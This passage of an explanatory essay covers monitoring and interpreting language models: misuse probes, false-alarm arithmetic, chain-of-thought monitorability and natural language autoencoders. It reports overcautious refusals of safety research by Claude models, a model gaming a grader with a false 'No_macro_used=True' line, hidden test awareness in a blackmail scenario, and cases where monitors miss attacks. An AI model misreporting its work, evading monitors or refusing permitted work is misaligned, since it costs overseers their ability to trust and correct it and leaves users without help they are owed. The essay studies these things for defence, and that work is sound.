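| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

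The linear probe looks usable on short inputs but misses nearly every attack in long ones, a failure that tests on short inputs alone would not reveal. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still averages over the whole input. A probe that used only the highest-scoring token missed no attacks in long inputs, but it raised false alarms on 44% of ordinary long inputs because at least one token in a million is quite likely to score high by chance. The selected probe, which averages over short windows, raised false alarms on 1.23% of them.

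Probes can also be trained directly on long inputs. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.34% of attacks in long inputs, but training cost 22 times as much.

Changing the pooling didn't help with every kind of unfamiliar input. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks disguised to look harmless, about twice as many as the judge missed. But its overall error was only 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for the judge, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The overall figure is low because it's a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense for a company with vast numbers of innocent users, but the 2.64% alone would give a buyer a poor idea of how many attacks the probe misses.

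Google has since put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model, and the percentages may not hold for its successors. Later work has moved from single requests to agents. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a small recurrent network that scores every token while the model is still writing, carrying a running summary from one token to the next. The network was trained on real and synthetic records of long agent sessions, and the paper reports that it is more accurate than linear or attention probes.

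### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose that a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The probe has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which means that it wrongly flags 1% of the conversations without the behaviour. In a million conversations:

- 100 contain the behaviour, and the probe flags 95 of them.
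- 999,900 don't, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

That makes 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about one in 106. In general, if r is the share of conversations with the behaviour, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate:

share of alarms that are real = s × r / [s × r + f × (1 − r)]

Here it is 0.9%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only five real alarms. For half the alarms to be real at the current sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Engineers can lower that rate by raising the probe's alarm threshold, but the probe then misses more real cases.

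If a reviewer needs three minutes for each alarm, the alarms from a million conversations take about 500 hours to review. Reviewers who have dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may also dismiss the next one, even if it is real. Automatically blocking every flagged conversation would be worse, because it would block about 105 innocent customers for each real case.

The number of alarms is also a poor measure of how common the behaviour is, because there would be more extra alarms if the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.01% than if the behaviour became twice as common.

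The 95% sensitivity figure is also hard to check. Reviewers would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen conversations to find one real case, so developers mostly measure sensitivity on cases they have written or generated, which may differ from real ones.

### Adding a second check

The usual answer is a cascade, in which the probe screens everything and a monitor that is more expensive to run examines what the probe can't settle. Suppose a second model checks all 10,094 alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. About 286 alarms remain, of which 86 are real, and reviewing them takes about 14 hours instead of 500. The two stages together catch 86% of real cases, compared with 95% for the probe alone. The 2% is probably optimistic, since innocent conversations that triggered the probe may be harder than average for the second model to classify.

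Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends only those in between to a language model. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the confidence intervals were wide and mostly overlapped. For very rare behaviour, it seems safer to send the highest-scoring requests to the language model as well, because innocent conversations can outnumber real cases even among those.

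*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a probe and a language-model monitor together gave better results than either did alone, even when the language model did worse than the probe. This suggests that they make different mistakes. The paper also points out that a false alarm at the first stage uses only some computation, because the user never notices it. Engineers can therefore set the first threshold low and spend the money they save on a stronger second model or on human reviewers.

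Anthropic has developed a similar cascade. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, its probes use all the model's layers and evaluate the request together with the reply, whereas Google's use one layer and only the request. Anthropic's probes are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they performed well when testers attacked them. Both companies' systems are designed to detect misuse by people.

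OpenAI also monitors its internal traffic for misbehaviour by its own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, starting with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check this chain of thought for signs of unwanted behaviour. This monitor doesn't need access to activations or labelled examples of each behaviour. When it raises an alarm, a reviewer can read the sentence that prompted it, whereas a probe gives only a number. But the monitor can't detect anything the model leaves out of its written reasoning, which a probe sometimes can.

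*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring a model's written reasoning promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites tests by Guan and colleagues in which most frontier models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Its own study of school-level maths problems found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. The written steps can therefore be an incomplete record even when there is nothing to hide.

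Models' written reasoning seems to be becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites other work from the same year that found lower monitorability in more capable models. The paper itself studies a design that could add to the problem, in which a model runs the same layers repeatedly and so does more of its computation without putting it into words.

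The OpenAI result is more direct evidence because it concerns what a monitor can detect from the text. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when given the chance. Some tasks probably also need more steps than a model can do silently. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues in which models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning. Monitoring written reasoning therefore protects more against complex misbehaviour than against simple acts that take little thought.

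The decline also varies over the course of training. In experiments on two small models, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers could make reasoning more monitorable, but it cites other studies in which monitorability levelled off or fell with longer training. Developers can also reduce monitorability by training a model against what its monitor reads.

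### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Jack Lindsey published his account on 3 December for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks. The team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

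One of Lindsey's reasons for monitoring activations is that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read the text would miss more. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic wants to catch such behaviour during training and deployment, and then find out what caused it.

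A probe can only look for something that someone has chosen in advance. Anthropic is also developing tools that translate activations into text, such as natural language autoencoders, which could reveal problems that nobody had thought to label. Lindsey says that current methods of monitoring activations are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but can already help to find problems that monitors of a model's text may miss. Google's results show how much a probe's misses can vary with the kind of input, even when the probe has only one task.

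### A detected state may not be the cause

A probe detects an internal state associated with a behaviour. Its alarms are useful for evaluation because they can direct reviewers to conversations that are more likely to contain the behaviour. But an alarm doesn't show that the state caused the behaviour, so it isn't a diagnosis.

A probe can predict a failure without detecting its cause, because engineers choose w and b to separate two groups of examples, and any difference between the groups can be enough to do that. Suppose most of the wrongful refusals in the supplier's 2,000 conversations involved gifts, because the person asking for the refund had no order number. The probe may then have learned to detect gifts, and it would predict wrongful refusals well as long as gifts and refusals went together. But if the assistant was refusing because of the missing order number, training it to treat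 gifts more generously wouldn't help, and the probe would miss customers who had lost their number.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared detecting false answers with correcting them. Probes could detect a warning signal in a model's activations before it began to answer. But using that signal to steer the model, which means altering its activations while it runs, failed to correct the answers in any of the seven models. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output was at least as good a guide to errors as the probes were.

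The failure shows that someone can have a working detector and still not know what to change. The detected state may still play a part in producing false answers, because steering is a crude intervention and several parts of a network may contribute to the same mistake.

For some purposes that's enough. The supplier could pass every flagged conversation to the retailer's staff, who would grant any refund that was due without needing to know why the assistant was about to refuse. To fix the cause of the refusals, engineers would have to alter the activations that represent the gift and those that represent the missing order number separately, and see which change makes the assistant grant the refund.

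## Explaining a behaviour from a model's internal activity

When a model refuses a refund request that mentions a gift and lacks an order number, engineers can begin to separate the two possible causes without looking inside the model. They can add an order number to the message about the gift, or delete one from an ordinary request, and see whether the model's decision changes. This works because they already suspect two causes. When a model does something nobody expected, such as answering an English question in Russian, they may have no cause in mind, and examining its activations can help them find possible ones.

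Some methods of reading activations show only which words or layers matter, while others describe the information the model holds and how it leads to the reply. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) combined several of these methods to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

### Which words matter

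Input attribution gives each part of a message a score for its effect on the output. The simplest version removes one phrase at a time:

score of a phrase = output with the full message − output without the phrase

Suppose the assistant's probability of refusing a refund is 0.90 for the full message. Without the words "it was a present" it is 0.88, and without "I don't have an order number" it is 0.30. The phrases score 0.02 and 0.60, so the missing order number affects the refusal far more. For long messages, engineers often use the gradient instead, which measures how fast the output changes as each input number changes slightly. One calculation gives the gradient for every token, but the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a whole phrase.

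Attribution often fails when a message contains the same information twice. If the customer also writes "I've lost the receipt", removing either phrase may leave the probability at 0.90, because the other is enough. Each phrase would then score zero, even if removing both would lead to a refund. Even correct scores don't show how the model processed the words.

### Where the model holds the information

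Activation patching applies the same idea inside the model. Engineers swap an activation between two runs and measure the change in output:

1. They write two messages that differ in one respect, such as whether the customer gives an order number.
2. They run the first message, which gets a refund, and record its activations.
3. They run the second, which gets a refusal, but overwrite its activation at one layer and token with the recorded one.
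4. They repeat this at other layers and tokens to find where the swap changes the reply.

A convenient output to measure is m, the logarithm of the odds that the assistant grants the refund. The share of the gap that a swap closes is:

(m with the swap − m in the second run) / (m in the first run − m in the second run)

If m is 2 in the first run, −3 in the second and 1 with the swap, the swap closes 4/5 of the gap, or 80%. Because the engineers changed the activation themselves, this is evidence of causation, not just correlation. To distinguish between the two causes the supplier suspects, they could take a refused message about a gift and swap in activations first from a copy with an order number, then from a copy that doesn't mention a gift. If only the first set of swaps leads to a refund, the missing order number caused the refusal.

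A swap carries over everything that differs between the two runs at that point, so the result can be misleading if the two messages also differ in length or tone. The model may also use the same information in several places, so that changing one of them does nothing even though the information matters. The method is also laborious, since a model with 60 layers and a message of 100 tokens give 6,000 places to try. The resulting map shows where the relevant information is but doesn't describe it.

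### What an activation contains

A single number in an activation usually has no clear meaning by itself. The common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own pattern across many of them and letting the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate the patterns. It converts an activation h into a much longer list of features, f, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

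f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise the average, over millions of activations, of:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the total strength of the features, so training favours using only a few at a time. Engineers also fix the length of each feature's pattern in W₂, because training could otherwise make the second term arbitrarily small by shrinking f and enlarging W₂. If λ is too small, the features stay mixed, and if it is too large, the rebuilt activation leaves out too much. An activation of 4,000 numbers might become a list of 100,000 features, of which 50 are above zero. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic did this with a one-layer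 network in 2023 and with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's tests, includes a diagnosis that used such features. Anthropic was following up AISI's finding that earlier Claude models refused to help with some safety research. On Anthropic's own set of reasonable requests, the Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% and Opus 4.6 refused 14%. Opus 4.6 refused one user who asked for code to make tests harder for a model to recognise. It said this would undermine safety evaluations, which is an odd reason, because tests are better when a model can't recognise them. The researchers worried that the model was hiding its real reason.

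Features for harmful and deceptive behaviour were active on the user's message, before the reply began. No further features for concealment or false excuses appeared where the model gave its reason. This supports the simpler account, that the model mistook the request for a harmful one, but doesn't prove it, because an active feature, like a probe's alarm, may accompany a behaviour without causing it.

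Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that SAE features have unpredictable gaps in coverage and can be hard to interpret. Some researchers doubt that the second network is necessary. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, and that people can understand most individual neurons in a modern network directly. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) give it some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons they selected steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

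### How the parts produce an output

An attribution graph connects features into an account of one output. Researchers choose a prompt and a token that the model wrote in response, and list the features active at each layer. They then estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the token, roughly by multiplying its strength by the gradient:

contribution of A to B ≈ strength of A × change in B per unit change in A

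Removing the weak links leaves a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt, through intermediate features, to the output. For a simple sum, it might run from the two numbers, through a feature for "ends in 1", to the last digit of the answer.

A graph can't show a step that has no corresponding feature. It also covers only one prompt, so a mechanism that explains one refusal may not explain the next. The links in the graph are estimates, and to confirm one, researchers have to suppress a feature and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

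Graphs like these came out of attempts to explain networks completely, an aim researchers have since scaled back. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic.

### Turning activations into text

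All these methods need a person to choose a contrast, label features or interpret a diagram. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead produces a written description of an activation. Nobody knows what an activation contains, so there are no correct descriptions to train on. The method therefore has a second model rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain a good deal of information about it.

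An NLA consists of a verbaliser, which turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, which stays unchanged throughout. Training repeats four steps:

1. The researchers run ordinary text through the model and record activations, h, at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through. They scale each activation to a length of 1.
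2. They insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token, and the verbaliser writes an explanation, z, of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and outputs an activation, R(z).
4. They adjust both models to reduce the squared error, ‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and activations as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes explanations that led to smaller errors more likely. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

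FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − R(z)‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that always output the average activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their average and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the explanations are true.

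The squared error does not reward the verbaliser for writing true or even readable statements. In early experiments, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their FVE rose. The researchers therefore begin by training both models on short analyses in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of a passage. This training alone brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from straying too far from the style of those analyses.

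The verbaliser's ordinary-looking English might still contain a code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

NLAs require a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each explanation describes a single activation and is hundreds of tokens long, so explaining every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The supplier could use an NLA on a few puzzling refusals, but probably not on all its traffic.

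### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a reply in Russian mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word wasn't needed to produce the behaviour. References to Russian appeared in the NLA explanations before the word "vodka", and the explanations described the user as someone who wrote in English but whose first language was Russian.

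The researchers then counted references to languages in the explanations for five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The explanations referred to the language of the eventual reply long before the model wrote anything in it. They hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbaliser wasn't mentioning languages at random.

A model that searches for a user's "real" language on such thin evidence has probably learned to do so. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. To predict those responses, a model would have to guess the original language from small traces in the English. The researchers searched the data and found such mismatched pairs.

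This diagnosis traces the behaviour back to training, and the evidence for its last step doesn't depend on the NLA, because anyone with access to the data can read the pairs. But people probably wouldn't have thought to look for mistranslated training data without some clue to what the model had inferred about the user. It is still unclear whether the pairs account for all the switching, which the researchers could test by training a copy of the model without them.

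### The rigged calculator

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt stated that users couldn't see the tool's output but that Opus 4.6 should report results accurately. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

From the reply alone, this could be deliberate deception, a failure to read the tool's output, or a habit of trusting its own arithmetic. The NLA explanations supported the third possibility, suggesting that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and returned to it when writing its reply. They also contained references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. Planned deception would probably have produced such references earlier, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy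 without planning it.

An attribution graph supports the claim that the model's precomputed answer outweighed the tool's result. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both fed into the final answer, but the link from the model's own calculation was stronger. Because the tool's output also contributed, the graph rules out the explanation that the model never read it.

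The graph is weaker evidence about deception, because a model that meant to mislead the user could also have relied on its own answer. Its links are also estimates, so a more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and see whether the reply became 492. The diagnosis covers only the computation inside the model, and doesn't explain why training left Opus 4.6 more inclined to rely on its own arithmetic than on its tools. Engineers would need to know that to prevent similar failures. If the retailer's assistant ignored a delivery date in the order database, a graph like this could show what had outweighed the date, but the supplier would still have to find out what caused the preference.

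### Editing an explanation

NLAs also allow a direct causal test. Researchers edit an explanation, have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and calculate the difference, Δ. They then add Δ to the model's activation while it runs, with a multiplier α that sets the strength:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The researchers tried this on Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanations suggested that by the end of that line, the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese". When they applied this change strongly enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and mostly ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

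The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the successes were clumsy ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). It may have failed because the plan is spread over several tokens or matters more at another layer, or because the reconstructor rebuilt it badly. The edited explanation also contained the word "mouse", so the change may just have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere.

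A second experiment avoided that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token. Steering the model with the resulting difference produced more odd numbers than steering it with a random change of the same kind, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the explanation described something the model used to choose its answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

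### Measuring unstated suspicion of a test

Anthropic also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without mentioning it. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, the model declined to do so and expressed no suspicion, but an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

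To turn such observations into a rate, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A second model graded the explanations, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of its 50 explanations referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the model's grades 97% of the time.

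A model's belief that it is in a test isn't observable, so they couldn't compare these rates with a correct answer. Instead, they made three changes that should raise or lower any such belief and checked whether the rates rose or fell accordingly.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares how often a model showed signs of being aware it was being tested, in tests and in real use. It reports these signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned a test, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% in real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. It was 4% in Claude Code sessions inside the company, but that was two of 50 sessions, both about designing evaluations. Of 16 evaluations, 10 had rates above 5%, and in 7 of those the model had never voiced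 any suspicion.

Next, the researchers steered the model towards or away from recognising a test. They recorded its activations on a prompt that described a test and on a matched prompt that didn't, then added or subtracted the difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the difference raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered that awareness.

For the last comparison, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who had made a compound in a laboratory and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several falls were small enough to be due to chance.

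The measure tracks something related to awareness, but the percentages may overstate how often a model believes it is being tested. The grader counted phrases such as "GPQA-style question", which names a well-known benchmark. A model can recognise where a question comes from without concluding that it is being tested, so some of the 26% on SWE-bench may reflect only that recognition.

The number of sampled tokens also affects the result. With 50 tokens sampled per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would count about 5% of transcripts as aware by mistake. The rate of under 1% on real conversations implies that such errors are rarer than one in 5,000 there. Misses are a bigger problem. If suspicion appears in only 1% of a reply's tokens, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. This probably explains why the NLA measure was lower than the rate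 of stated suspicion on the blackmail test, where replies were thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

Anthropic has since changed its method. For newer models, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects evaluation awareness to a particular choice the model made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a model could get the same score whether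 it becomes more cautious or more reckless when it suspects a test.

### Other ways to read an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as whether the user is a native English speaker. Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer, often because they put the information into the prompt themselves. Anthropic applied one to the refused request for harder-to-recognise tests, and the oracle described a "harmful request requiring refusal", which matched the SAE features.

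An oracle is useful when engineers know what to ask, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by as much as 10%, and that the oracles produced confident but made-up explanations. An NLA receives no question, so a mention of Russian in its output is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

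The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts, which separates what the model is generally disposed to say from what it is saying in one context. In some safety tests, the list included "fake" and "fictional" when the model had voiced no suspicion. When researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it hadn't before. This intervention gives more direct evidence that unstated awareness can affect a test's result than an NLA's description does.

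The lens can list only single tokens, so it misses many concepts that take several words to express. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results from an improved version that discards noisy readings.

### False details in the explanations

NLA explanations often contain confabulations, plausible statements that are false. One explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme of a text were more often true than names and quotations, and that statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore read explanations for repeated themes and confirm anything important by another method. They can check an explanation's statements about the text by reading the text, but they can't check its statements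 about the model's reasoning this way.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations, depending on the model. Some of these claims may correctly describe what the model was planning to write, which the source text couldn't confirm. The explanations were still informative, since another model that read only the explanation could pick out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

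False details can survive training because they help the reconstructor. One source text gave a singer's stage name and real name, and the explanation gave several wrong names as the real one. These still conveyed that the text was about somebody's real name, which is probably enough to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a similar case in which reconstruction depends on wording whose content is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) concludes more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

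More training may not reduce false claims. In Anthropic's experiments their rate stayed roughly flat, while in Lek and colleagues' three retrained NLAs, false claims and writing faults both increased as the FVE rose. Lek and colleagues' alternative training method rewards explanations for narrowing down the range of possible activations, even when the best single guess stays the same. It kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of confabulation.

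*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee a truthful explanation. Suppose a verbaliser swapped every "refund" with "exchange" and vice versa, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The FVE would be the same, but the explanation would mislead anyone who read it. Anthropic's paraphrasing tests found little sign of a hidden code in the NLAs for its Claude models. But Denamganaï tested two of the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, and found signs of private conventions between verbaliser and reconstructor in the one for Gemma-3-12B.

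Denamganaï also used these two NLAs to test what a reader can learn from their explanations. The reader, a language model, tried to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the other accounts were just as fluent but had one or two details changed. Its scores were scaled so that 0% matches its performance with mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect. It scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other when it read the explanations, and at least 92% when it read the conversation itself.

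Anyone who has the conversation can answer such questions without an NLA, so Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the conversation alone doesn't show. Running the model again without the hint gave the correct answer. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and replacing them with text from an activation oracle helped little.

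## Testing whether an explanation is correct

Fluent explanations of a model's activations can leave out what caused its answer, as they did with Denamganaï's hint. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the behaviour. Readers can't judge faithfulness by how sensible an explanation sounds, because they tend to believe explanations that match their expectations. An explanation can match those expectations and still be unrelated to the model.

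### Explanations that ignore the model

A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that maps from some popular methods looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has no access to the classifier. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", regardless of what the classifier used.

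One simple check is to compute a saliency map for a trained network, replace the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compute the map again. If the map explained what the network had learned, it should now look very different. In tests, maps based on plain gradients and maps from a method called GradCAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients, stayed almost the same even when randomization had erased everything the network had learned.

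"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes another check, in which networks were trained on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. If a method produces the same saliency map for such a network as for one trained on the true labels, the map can't explain how the network connects images with their true labels.

Inspecting the maps by eye was less reliable than measuring how much they had changed. With one method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. But the correlation between the original and new maps, counting positive and negative values separately, fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

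*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check's result depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model, so a method that reversed every correct explanation would also pass.

### Intervening and predicting

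A stricter test is to work out what an explanation implies and check whether it happens. Suppose the supplier's engineers have added and deleted order numbers and concluded that the retailer's assistant refuses refunds because the number is missing.

Their explanation should also predict decisions on new requests, and the engineers need a baseline to compare its score with. If the assistant grants 85 of 100 requests, always guessing "refund" would predict 85 decisions correctly, so an explanation that predicts 88 gets only three more right.

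Requests on which rival explanations predict different outcomes are more informative than requests on which they agree. Suppose an assistant refuses some refund requests, and the possible explanations are that the order number is missing or that the item was a gift. If the assistant is reacting to gifts, it should refuse gifts that have an order number and refund ordinary purchases that lack one. The order-number explanation predicts the opposite in both cases. If the order-number explanation correctly predicts the outcome of 34 out of 40 such requests, the gift explanation is right about only the other six, which still need explaining.

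Interventions inside a model are harder to interpret. Any large change to an activation may disrupt the model, so researchers compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. Interventions can also miss a real cause. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, mentions "self-repair", in which other parts of a network make up for the one that researchers have disabled. The disabled part then seems unimportant, even if the model normally relies on it.

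The same tests apply to a model's statements about itself. In the odd-number experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned the formula that rewarded even numbers. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it always gave an odd number when they left the formula out, and that a larger reward made even numbers more likely. Anyone who relied on the model's statements would have missed what changed its answer.

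A more troubling case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's instructions prohibited macros, which are stored sequences of commands, but it used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The NLA explanations described this as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task, a motive the model's written output never mentioned. The script proves that the line was false. The evidence for the motive is weaker because it comes from a method that often produces false claims. An experiment that removed any sign of a grader would have tested the motive better.

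### Three standards for an interpretation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpreting a model could be a way to evaluate it, because an account of how the model works could expose shortcuts that its scores don't reveal. They argue that researchers can trust such an account only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

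A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. Lee and colleagues connect this standard with repairing known faults, because a repair tests the claim about what caused the fault. They cite a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays by first estimating concepts that doctors chose, then using those estimates to reach its grade. When experts corrected the estimates, the grades improved significantly, as they should if the model relied on them.

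Lee and colleagues give the example of an SAE feature that researchers had identified, using activations from chats, as representing refusal. The feature didn't carry over when the same model processed text from the web, which Lee and colleagues present as evidence that such interpretations fall short of the standard. But the claim that the feature represented refusal was falsifiable, and the web text falsified it, at least outside chats. Such a claim would be more likely to fall short if researchers could always reply that the feature means something else in a new setting. To prevent that, they would have to state in advance where the claim should hold and what result would refute it. Lee and colleagues do ask for clear criteria of success and failure.

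Reproducibility is meant to help when a model's output looks acceptable but its reasoning may not be. For example, a system might translate "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the noun needs a gender, and choose the masculine *el doctor*. The translation is valid, but the system may have assumed that doctors are men.

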